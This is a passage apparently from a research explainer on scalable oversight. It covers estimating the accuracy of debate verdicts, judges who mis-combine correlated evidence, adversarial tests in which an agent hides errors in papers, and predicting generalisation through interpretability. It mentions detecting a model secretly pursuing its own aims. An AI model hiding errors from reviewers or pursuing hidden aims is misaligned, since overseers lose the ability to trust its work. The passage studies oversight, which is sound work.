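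Researchers still need to know how accurate the verdicts are. They can measure accuracy on questions with known answers, but applying the result to other questions assumes that the procedure generalises, which is the same assumption the developer wanted to test in the model.

A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a debate procedure is right about 84 per cent of yes/no questions with known answers, and that its verdicts match a model's answers on 70 per cent of questions nobody can answer. If the procedure is as accurate on the new questions, and its errors are independent of the model's, the earlier formula for agreement puts the model's accuracy at

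$$\frac{0.70-(1-0.84)}{2\times 0.84-1} \approx 79\%.$$

If the procedure's accuracy has fallen to 75 per cent on the new questions, the same rate of agreement implies the model is 90 per cent accurate. If the procedure is still 84 per cent accurate but its errors may be related to the model's, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 54 to 86 per cent.

Moving the assumption from the model to the procedure can still be worthwhile, because researchers could validate one procedure thoroughly and use it on many models. A procedure that breaks a question into small steps might also transfer better if the steps in an unanswerable question resemble steps that people are known to judge well.

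Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the steps will be that simple in safety research. To decide whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, for example, experts might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a different model is, and they could easily disagree. Decomposition helps if people judge the steps more reliably than the whole question, but nobody knows how often they do in alignment research.

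Their other objection is that a judge can assess every step correctly and still combine them wrongly. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, all ten would be misleading about once in ten million cases. But if half of each paper's risk comes from a theory of how models behave that all ten rely on, and that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, all ten will be misleading about 10 per cent of the time. A judge could assess every paper correctly, including its 20 per cent risk, and still be far too confident in the overall conclusion by treating the risks as independent. Existing forms of debate treat a claim as a chain of deductions, so they have no satisfactory way to handle evidence of this kind.

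Researchers can test some of this with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how well AI agents predict sets of related events, which requires them to combine correlated evidence. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team use an agent to help find them. The second test could show which errors a review procedure misses, but it can include only errors the first team and its agent can think of.

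### Predicting how a model will generalise

Researchers would not need to measure a model's performance on the real task if they could predict it. To predict it, they would need to know how the model's training, and perhaps what happens inside the model, determines its behaviour on questions unlike those it trained on. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) list this as a problem for future research and suggest that the answer might come from interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model, or from learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples.

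A prediction could replace a measurement only if it estimated the model's accuracy on the real task and the uncertainty of that estimate. It would also have to cover changes in the type of question. The formula that Bertran and colleagues used for repeated scoring does not cover such changes.

Known answers are also useful here, because researchers can check predictions against them. Clymer and colleagues' pairs of training and test sets would make a reasonable trial. A researcher with a theory could predict the accuracy for each pair before training any models, then compare the prediction errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that accuracy won't change. Beating that rule might be hard, because the pattern that Clymer and colleagues suspected of causing their models' mistakes only weakly predicted those mistakes.

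A theory that passed would still have been tested only on questions with checkable answers. It would be more convincing if it depended on something that researchers can measure without knowing the answers. Suppose a theory correctly predicted that a certain probe always follows whichever feature varies most in the model's internal activity. A developer could find that feature for a set of unverified political claims and compare it with the claims' political leaning, which is much easier to label than their truth. If the two matched closely, the developer would know not to trust the probe on those claims. If they didn't match, the probe might be tracking the truth or some other feature that nobody had labelled.
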